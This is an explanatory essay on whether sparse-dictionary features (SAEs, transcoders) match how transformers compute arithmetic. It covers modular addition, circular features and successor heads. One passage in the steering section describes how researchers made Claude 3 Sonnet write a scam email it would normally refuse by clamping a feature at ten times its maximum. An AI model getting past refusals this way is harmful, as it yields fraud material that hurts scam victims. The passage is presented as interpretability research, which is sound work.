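# Do sparse features found in transformers match the computations used for arithmetic?

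## What a sparse feature is, and how to test whether a model uses it

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, hold their intermediate results as long vectors of numbers. A single number in a vector rarely has a meaning that a person can name. Sparse dictionary methods rewrite the vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

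Arithmetic is a good place to test whether the network also computes with such features. Every prompt has a known correct result, and people can write down the candidate algorithms in advance, such as adding digit by digit with a carry, or turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. Researchers have studied the question in one-layer networks trained for a single task and in general models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

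### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, short numbers) and keeps one vector at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads, indexed by $h$, carry information from earlier positions to the current one. In the prompt "24+38=", information about 24 can influence the answer at the equals sign only after attention has carried it there. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons multiplies the stream by a set of input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the function's output, to the stream. After the last layer,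 an output matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which makes individual neurons hard to use as units of analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one proposed cause, superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions be only roughly at right angles. Features that are active together then interfere with each other, so the arrangement works well only if each feature is rarely active. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. Feature A is represented as +1 and feature B as −1, and later neurons detect A from positive values and B from negative values.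 This works as long as A and B rarely occur together.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a great many, a second network might recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ and rebuilds it. Each feature $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$, an offset $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. Templeton and colleagues used this form:

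$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The squared term in the loss penalises errors in reconstructing $x$. The other term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared term. The factor $\|d_i\|$ stops the SAE from lowering this penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, a rule known as TopK.

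*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active, and the decoder is what the feature writes when it is active. Several of the tests described later cover only one of the two.

The reconstruction is never perfect. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied the small open model Pythia-70M, where the leftover $x - \hat{x}$ was between 1% and 15% of the variance. They kept the leftover in their analysis as a separate component, and deleting the residual-stream leftovers severely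 hurt the model's performance. An account that consists only of features omits whatever the model computes in the leftover.

A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Its input is the input of an MLP layer, and its output should equal that layer's output. In Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

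where $\text{TC}(x)$ is again a decoder bias plus a weighted sum of decoder directions. An SAE, then, describes what a vector contains, while a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation. The reason for wanting the stand-in is that it makes connections between features easy to calculate. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

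$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. There is no such fixed number between SAE features on either side of a real MLP, because one feature affects the other through all the neurons in between, and that effect changes with the input. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and attribution graphs, which map the connections active on one prompt, both build on the fixed dot product.

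### Why a low loss does not identify the mechanism

The SAE loss depends on the model only through $x$. Replacing every layer after $x$ with random weights would change neither the loss nor the dictionary that minimises it. The dictionary can therefore include a feature for a direction that no later layer uses, if that direction accounts for enough variance, and can omit a direction that the answer depends on if its variance is small. Templeton and colleagues described their objective as a proxy and said they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features capture the model's computations.

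A transcoder's loss depends on both the input and the output of a layer, so it rules out more, but it still compares only outputs. Two functions that give the same outputs on the training text get the same error, however differently they compute them, and the sparsity penalty then favours the one with less total activity, whether or not it resembles the original MLP. Olah (2025), in the explicitly preliminary note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the field moved from modelling representation to modelling computation without noticing how much more could go wrong. A basis for describing activations may be awkward, but it does not mislead about what they contain, whereas a replacement for a computation can have clean features and fit the training data well while using a different method that would behave differently on unusual inputs. He calls agreement in the method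 itself mechanistic faithfulness. He also points out that a transcoder can diverge only so far, since it replaces a single layer and has to match that layer's true output. Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows them, in a toy model built from logical operations, turning a circuit of several steps into a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour.

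An SAE can explain most of the variance in a set of activations while recovering few of the directions that generated them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the frequent ones, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

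These percentages do not transfer to language models, because thirty-two random directions per dimension is a severe test and nobody knows how many directions per dimension a real residual stream contains. But 71% is in the range that people accept for real dictionaries, and the dictionary in this test reached that score while missing nearly all of the directions.

### Tests, from weak to strong

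We therefore need evidence other than the loss to show that a model uses a feature. We can roughly rank the usual tests by how many wrong hypotheses each would rule out.

The easiest test is to look at the inputs on which a feature is active. If it is active on 24+38, 17+45 and 50+12 but not on sums with other totals, it appears to detect a total of 62. For large dictionaries, a language model writes the description and another run of the model scores it against new examples. When two properties of the input occur together, a description can fit every example and still name the wrong one. Liu and Deng add that even an accurate description of when a feature is active doesn't show what would change if someone suppressed it. The scores also differ little between fully trained SAEs and ones whose training was restricted. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from the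 open model Gemma-2-2B, while holding the encoder or the decoder at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The mildest restriction lets each decoder direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves some room for learning, so the result is weaker evidence against the scores than it would be if the features were entirely random.

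Decoding, also called probing, starts from the quantity instead of the feature. A researcher trains a simple classifier to predict from the activations, say, whether a sum has a carry, and measures its accuracy on new prompts. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. The classifier can also succeed by detecting something merely associated with the target, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the neuron that best distinguished texts with the phrase from texts without it. The average score was 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the text on which each neuron was most active contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases. For transcoder features, the figure was 75.6%.

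Ablation is the first test that intervenes on the model. It sets feature $i$ to zero by subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation, then runs the rest of the model. If the answer gets worse, something downstream depended on that contribution. The result is more informative when the damage is specific. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature for apostrophes, the main effect was a lower score for a following "s", as one would predict for a feature that helps to complete "let's". A general fall in addition accuracy is much less informative, because removing a feature that means "a number comes next" would cause one too. Liu and Deng removed features whose weights pointed to particular output tokens. For each one, they separately removed a comparison feature as a control, with equal decoder length and active at the same position. In 88–100% of pairs, the chosen feature had the larger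 effect on its predicted token.

Ablation can make a feature look more or less important than it is. If a feature always lies between 3 and 5 on addition prompts, zeroing it puts later layers in a state that did not occur in training, and the resulting errors may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Marks and colleagues reduced this problem by substituting the average value when they evaluated their circuits. Ablation can also miss features that have backups. If two features both supply the carry and later neurons need only one of them, removing either does no harm, and both look irrelevant until they are removed together. A useful complement is to delete everything except the proposed parts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B still got 86% of additions right, down from 95%, with only 28 neurons left working in one MLP layer.

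Whereas ablation removes a feature, steering adds its decoder direction or fixes the feature at a high value. Templeton and colleagues got Claude 3 Sonnet to write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do, by holding a scam-email feature at ten times its maximum. The feature never reaches that value on its own, so the off-distribution concern is greater than with ablation. A more fundamental problem is that steering tests only the decoder direction. It doesn't use the encoder, and the same vector would have the same effect if it came from another source.

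Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, gives an extreme example of this, using the arrangement in which A writes +1 and B writes −1 on one dimension. If a dictionary entry's encoder and decoder both point in the −1 direction, the entry is active when B is present. When A is present, the encoder gives a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero, so ablating the entry removes nothing. But steering with a negative multiple of the entry pushes in the +1 direction and produces an output of A. In a toy model with 32 features and 8 dimensions, Bal found five such pairs, in which the ablation effect was exactly zero and the steering effect was strong and specific. Researchers commonly ignore sign when matching entries to features, and would count these pairs as successes. The paper is a single-author preprint, mostly about the toy model. Its audit of a public GPT-2 dictionary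 recovered only seven concepts, one of them with an inactive entry, which is too few to estimate a rate.

An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation on one prompt (the base) with its value from another (the source). For a set $F$ of SAE features, Cunningham and colleagues computed

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in F}\left(f_i(x_{\text{source}}) - f_i(x_{\text{base}})\right) d_i$$

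In arithmetic, we can work out from the hypothesis exactly what the patched model should answer. Let the base be 43+25=68, which has no carry, and the source 47+25=72, which has one. If $F$ holds only the carry, the patched model should answer 78, which is the answer to neither prompt. A wrong hypothesis is unlikely to produce 78. It is more likely to produce 72, a sign that the swap copied the whole answer. The inserted values are also ones that the model really produced, which avoids the worst of the steering problem, though no real prompt combines 3+5 in the ones place with a carry. If source and base differ in several ways at once, $F$ may carry any of those differences. A supervised method such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the subspace where swaps work best, may also find one that works even though the model doesn't normally rely on it. And the change still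 enters through decoder directions, so a successful swap is stronger evidence about how later layers use the quantity than about how earlier layers computed it.

Comparing connections addresses that gap. This test uses the weights to check whether a feature reads from and writes to the same directions as some part of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for single neurons. In the models they studied, each MLP neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$, and at high activation it responds mainly to their sum or their difference, depending on the sign of its output. They counted a transcoder feature as a neuron feature if its encoder was close to the sum or difference and its decoder was close to the same neuron's output vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. Jacobian alignment extends the comparison to a whole layer by checking whether small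 changes in the input have the same effects in the layer and the transcoder.

A match of this kind is hard to attribute to the choice of prompts, because the weight comparison doesn't use any. But a feature can closely match a neuron and have nothing to do with addition, so the comparison should be paired with an intervention. Failure to match is also ambiguous, because a one-neuron criterion could miss features that combine several neurons. For the concept "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that each combined two to four neurons and had a cleaner meaning than any of them. The number of matches also depends partly on how the dictionary was trained. When they started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

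### A small example: two kinds of even

There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 additions of two numbers from 10 to 99, and the first number is even in 45 × 90 = 4,050 of them. In those 4,050, the sum is even exactly when the second number is even, because adding an even number doesn't change parity. The second number and the sum are both even in 2,025 prompts, such as 24+38=62, and both odd in the other 2,025, such as 24+37=61.

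Suppose a feature $F$ is active on the first half and silent on the second. "The sum is even" and "the second operand, $b$, is even" both describe $F$ perfectly, and a classifier for either quantity gets 100%. Ablating $F$ does not distinguish the two, because a model that uses the parity of $b$ to compute the sum will go wrong if it loses either parity. An interchange intervention within this set also fails, because moving $F$ from 24+37 into 24+38 should make the answer odd on both readings.

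The dictionary may have merged the two features from the start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. Merging them even lowers the SAE loss. Suppose the model has two orthogonal unit directions, $u$ for an even sum and $v$ for an even second operand, so that the activation is $u + v$ whenever both are on. Two dictionary features reproduce this with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. One feature with decoder $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and activation $\sqrt{2}$ reproduces it equally well with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Merging happens only if the two coincide in the data used to train the dictionary. An SAE trained on ordinary text could keep them apart, but a researcher who tests it on the restricted prompts could still confuse them.

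Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its output agreed with profession 61.9% of the time and with gender 87.4%. Using SAEs that had been trained on other data, a person then removed the features that looked related to gender. Agreement with profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

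In the addition example, any prompt with an odd first number can separate the two descriptions. In 25+38=63 the second operand is even and the sum is odd, while in 25+37=62 the second operand is odd and the sum is even. If $F$ is active on 25+38 and inactive on 25+37, it tracks whether the second operand is even. If it is active only on 25+37, it tracks whether the sum is even. The two descriptions agree on exactly half of the 8,100 prompts, so the wrong one predicts $F$'s activity no better than chance.

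This establishes what $F$ responds to. To find out what later layers do with it, we can take 25+38 as the base input and replace its value of $F$ with values from different source inputs.

| Source prompt | If $F$ means "sum is even" | If $F$ means "second operand is even" |
|---|---|---|
| 24+38=62 | answer becomes even | answer stays 63 |
| 24+37=61 | answer stays 63 | answer becomes even |
| 25+37=62 | answer becomes even | answer becomes even |

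The prompts 24+38 and 24+37 separate the hypotheses. The prompt 25+37 also lies outside the restricted set but does not separate them, because it differs from the base in both respects. If no swap has any effect, either the model does not use $F$ or it has another source for the same information. A likely source is a partner feature for "odd", which would stay active on the base prompt and contradict the inserted value, so the swap should include both features. The layer also matters, because changing the parity of the second operand after the model has computed the sum will not alter the answer, even if an earlier layer relied on that parity.

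## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

To compare a dictionary with a mechanism, we need a network whose mechanism someone has worked out by other means. The best-known case is a small transformer trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the weights and activations, without a sparse dictionary, to work out how such a network gets its answers.

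Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and should output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. It has four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those and did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorised pairs could not supply the answers to unseen ones, so the network must have learned a general method.

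### Addition by rotation

The method is easiest to see modulo 10. The ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 36° apart, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Adding these angles gives 540°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 180°, the position of 5, just as subtracting 10 from 15 leaves 5.

The network uses several circles, each with 113 positions. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector, maps $n$ to the pair $(\cos w_k n, \sin w_k n)$, a point at angle $w_k n$. This is a Fourier feature with period $113/k$. At $k=14$, adding 1 to $n$ turns the point by about 45°. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were non-negligible in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

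Write $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles. Adding them requires the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

The right-hand sides contain products of a term in $a$ and a term in $b$, which adding embeddings cannot produce. Attention can compute products because each head multiplies the vector it copies from a position by the weight it gives that position. In this network, the weights are waves in $a$ and $b$. Two of the heads copy waves of the same frequency as their weights ($k=35$ in one head, $k=52$ in the other), so their outputs contain the required products. The other two heads mostly amplify all five frequencies. The MLP also computes products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of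 the variance in the neuron's activation.

The last step compares the total with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

The neurons have already computed the terms in $a+b$, and the terms in $c$ are constants in the output weights, so this step is linear. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With only one frequency, the correct answer would beat some wrong answers by a tiny margin. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at $k=14$, but −0.990 at $k=35$. The network adds the waves of all five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high at every one.

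### How Nanda and colleagues checked the account

Part of the evidence comes from the weights. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, almost fully describe the matrix that maps neurons to logits. The residual's norm is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The functions $\cos w_k(a+b)$ and $\sin w_k(a+b)$ explain 93–98% of the variance in the activations along these directions.

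The ablations are stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 113 answers (4.73). When they kept the ten directions and removed everything else, the loss halved. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing any other frequency did not. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted quadratics, which left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by 3%. I wouldn't read much into the halving or the 3% rise, because the loss starts so close to zero. The contrast with 5.27 matters more, and it shows that the proposed parts are both necessary and sufficient.

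Four more networks, trained from other random initializations, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) repeated the embedding analysis for addition modulo 97. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding and about 75% in the embeddings of two networks without attention.

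One step is not fully explained, because a ReLU neuron cannot multiply and a fitted quadratic describes the neuron's output but not how the neuron computes it. Later work on this step found a different algorithm.

### A second algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention. In others they fixed every attention weight to the same constant, so the MLP received only the sum of the two embeddings and had to do all the nonlinear computation. Both kinds usually learned embeddings arranged in circles. The networks with ordinary attention added angles as described above, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm.

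With constant attention, the MLP effectively sees the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For a given total, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. The lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. It doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint is on, and an absolute value discards that information. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ then doubles the half-angle in the formula and gives the angle of the total.

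The two algorithms produce slightly different logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor makes Pizza's confidence depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$. If they lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same midpoint, but their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles with different frequencies largely solves this problem, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

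Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by reducing the embeddings of a constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance.

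When constant and ordinary attention were blended, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% had circular embeddings, and the share fell to 6–12% with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, requiring the four main components of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so some of the others may have used mixtures of waves. Still, these counts make me doubt the claim in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, based on one run per architecture, that sparse Fourier representations are universal in this task.

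Neither correct answers nor the circles therefore identify the algorithm. Even an interchange intervention would fail to distinguish the two networks if it only moved $a$ to another point on all its circles, because that would just change the sum, and both networks would answer the new sum correctly. The networks differed in how the size of their logits varied and in how small changes in each embedding affected those logits.

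### What a sparse dictionary would make of a circle

Suppose a model stores the last digit of a number as one of ten points on a circle of radius 1, and we train an SAE on those points. The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe an actual trained SAE.

The dictionary closest to the rotation has four features, one for each direction along the two axes: right, left, up and down. (It needs four because a ReLU feature cannot be negative.) The digit 2 sits at 72°, which is the point (0.31, 0.95), so "right" is active at 0.31 and "up" at 0.95. The reconstruction is exact, and the sparsity cost, the sum of the activations, is 1.26. The digits 0 and 5 lie on an axis and cost 1. The digits 1, 4, 6 and 9 cost 1.40, and 2, 3, 7 and 8 cost 1.26. The mean is

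$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 4 \times 1.40 + 4 \times 1.26}{10} \approx 1.26$$

The alternative is ten features, one per digit. Let $d_k$ be the unit vector that points at digit $k$, and let the feature "ends in $k$" write $d_k$ and have the activation

$$f_k(x) = \text{ReLU}(5.24\, d_k \cdot x - 4.24)$$

The feature has activation 1 at its own digit. It is just off at the two neighbours, where $d_k \cdot x = \cos 36° \approx 0.81$, and off at the other seven digits. The reconstruction is again exact, with one active feature and an L1 penalty of 1. No dictionary with unit-length decoders can reconstruct the input exactly with a lower penalty, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths.

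Both dictionaries have zero error, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which is about a fifth lower for the ten labels. The gap grows with more circles. If a number modulo 113 lies on five circles of equal size, the penalty averages about 6.4 with axis features and is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ with a single feature for that number, although the dictionary then needs 113 such features. A TopK SAE has no penalty, and with two active features allowed it could learn either solution. In a real model, however, the $k$ active features would also have to represent everything else in the vector, and a label would leave more of them free because it uses only one.

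The labels would also do well in most of the tests from the previous section, even if the model adds by rotation. Descriptions such as "ends in 7" would be accurate. Ablating that feature would ruin sums with a 7 and leave the others alone, and such specific damage usually counts as good evidence. Swapping "ends in 3" for "ends in 7" would move the activation from one point on the circle to another, and the model would give the answer for 7. The evidence of rotation is that the ten decoder directions lie in one plane, in order, and later weights read the plane's two coordinates. Nanda and colleagues saw the equivalent when ten directions accounted for the scores of 113 answers, far fewer directions than a separate, unrelated rule for each answer would need.

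In a transcoder, the labels could implement a different algorithm from the MLP's. Suppose an MLP reads two digits from two separate planes and writes the point for the last digit of their total. A transcoder could use 100 features, each active for one pair of digits, such as 7 and 8, and each writing the correct point. Only one feature would be active per prompt, the minimum possible, and there would be no error. This addition table would get a perfect score even if the MLP itself used waves. The transcoder could not use ten simpler features of the form "the total ends in 5", because a feature's input would be a number that depends on $a$ plus a number that depends on $b$. The average input over the ten pairs whose total ends in 5 is therefore the same as over the ten pairs whose total ends in 6, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

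Labels such as "ends in 7" can still fairly describe what a vector contains, since they are true whenever the feature is active. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes that the indicators "the sum is $c$", once centred, span the same space as the full set of waves in $a+b$. For a modulus $p$, this space has $p-1$ dimensions and contains every function of the sum that averages to zero. The network of Nanda and colleagues used only ten of its 112 dimensions, so waves described that network more compactly. Labels also fairly describe the mechanism wherever later weights treat each number separately, for example once the model has one logit per answer, or if it looks up a fact about 7 that is unrelated to 6 or 8. They are misleading when the same weights handle all the numbers, as in a rotation.

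Training experiments partly support the calculation. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports results from ReLU SAEs trained with this kind of penalty on points from a whole circle. Larger dictionaries covered the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly as the number of features grew into the dozens. Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE could use much of its capacity on a few common shapes such as circles and miss rarer features, but they did not establish whether this happens in real models.

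When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and extra features soon brought no benefit. The formula for $f_k$ suggests why, since its threshold of 4.24 is right only for points at distance 1. At distance 2 the features for neighbouring digits also activate, and at distance 0.8 even the correct feature does not. A real model could have fixed or varying distances. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found mostly localised features that together cover curved structures, although the dictionaries had not completely divided these structures into one feature per region.

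Few published studies seem to have trained sparse dictionaries on modular-addition networks, and their results so far don't address whether the features match the computation. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) followed a small network as it learned addition modulo 53. They used an SAE's activations to compute an effective number of features, which rises as total activity spreads more evenly over the dictionary. This number fell sharply when the network began to generalise, which is good evidence that the representation became simpler. But the measure doesn't show whether the features are waves or labels. For the circle of ten digits, the same activations would give about 4 with the axis features and 10 with the labels.

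*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used crosscoders, dictionaries in which one set of features reconstructs several layers at once. A training penalty pushed each MLP neuron to get most of its input from a single feature on any given example. In a small model that writes children's stories, the largest feature's share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 92% increased the error by about a quarter. In a modular-addition transformer, the error rose sharply once the share passed about 60%. A plausible reason is that neurons in this task have to combine $a$ with $b$, so a feature about one of the numbers can't supply nearly all of the input. The experiment measured how concentrated the input was, so it doesn't show whether the features resembled the known waves.

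### Circles in language models

A circle is hard to describe with one-dimensional features because its two coordinates depend on each other. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds that each have their own direction never occur together. Points around a full circle fit neither case, because knowing the cosine narrows the sine down to two values, and the sine and cosine are usually both nonzero.

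They also expected SAEs to split such features into many directions in the same plane, for the reason given in the calculation above. So to find circles, they grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the result. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, they found one in which the days of the week formed a circle in the right order, another for the months, and another for the years of the 20th century. In the open model Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

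Engels and colleagues describe the circles as closer to cones, because another direction encodes an intensity that grows with the radius. This could explain why separate features appear even though the radius varies. If an activation includes its radius as a coordinate, an encoder can subtract 4.24 times that coordinate instead of a fixed 4.24, and the labels then work at every distance. This is my extrapolation from the illustration, and nobody has tested it on these dictionaries. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives an example where the months also undulate in a third dimension, so even the cone may be a simplification.

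Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with the circle of weekdays by giving them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right, while GPT-2 got only 8, about what guessing among seven days would give. A model can therefore contain a neat circle of weekdays and still be unable to add with it.

In Mistral, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. They tried both a plane fitted to the days by supervised training and the plane from the group of SAE features. At layer 8, where both planes came from, the target day's logit exceeded the original answer's by an average of 2.58 with the supervised plane and 2.01 with the SAE plane. Two layers earlier,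 the supervised plane had no useful effect, while the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32. The SAE had found a direction-independent structure that persisted across layers, while the supervised fit to a few dozen prompts had not.

Swapping one day for another is a limited test, as described above, because seven separate labels would also pass it. Positions that correspond to no day are more informative. Engels and colleagues set the activation to points on a grid of radii and angles, and the model's answer followed the angle. They also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" lie on the circle slightly towards Sunday. Both results favour a continuous angle over seven unrelated labels. They do not show how Mistral adds the number of days to that angle; it could use a Clock, a Pizza or something else. Here the dictionary did contain the structure that the model used, but as a plane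 shared by a group of features, and Engels and colleagues question whether individual SAE features are the right units for explaining the computation.

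## Adding one and comparing years

Some of the first comparisons between dictionary features and a known numeric mechanism in general language models used two tasks easier than addition. The model had to name either the next item in a sequence, such as 4 after 3 or Tuesday after Monday, or a year later than a given one. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards, but for both tasks researchers had located the relevant parts of the model without a dictionary.

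### Heads that add one

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found that a single attention head can take the step from 3 to 4. Whatever a head copies passes through a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$. Gould and colleagues set the attention weights aside and calculated what a head writes when it copies from one token $t$ only. Its direct contribution to the logits is then

$$W_U W_{OV}\, x_t, \qquad x_t = \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

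where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $\text{MLP}_0$ the first MLP layer and $W_U$ the output matrix.

They calculated this for eight ordered lists, including the numbers 1 to 200, number words, letters, months and days. A head is correct on a token if the next item gets a higher score than any other item in the same list, and it counts as a successor head if it is correct on more than half of all tokens. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters contain such heads, though GPT-2 Large does not. In Pythia-1.4B, the study's main subject, the best head scored eight times as high as the second-best. On 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, replacing this head's direct contribution with its average lowered the correct answer's logit more than doing the same to any other head.

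Everything after the first MLP layer in the formula is linear, so each feature in $x_t$ adds its own contribution to the logits. To find these features, Gould and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features, about one for every number, on $x_t$ for the numbers 0 to 500, with and without a leading space, and for the other lists. They then removed one feature at a time from a number's reconstruction and noted which removal most reduced the probability of the successor.

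Numbers with the same final digit usually had the same most important feature. In a group such as 3, 13, 23, ..., 93, an average of 58.5% of the numbers shared the same top feature, while some other feature mattered more for the rest. The dictionary was large enough to have a separate feature for each number, so its size did not force this sharing.

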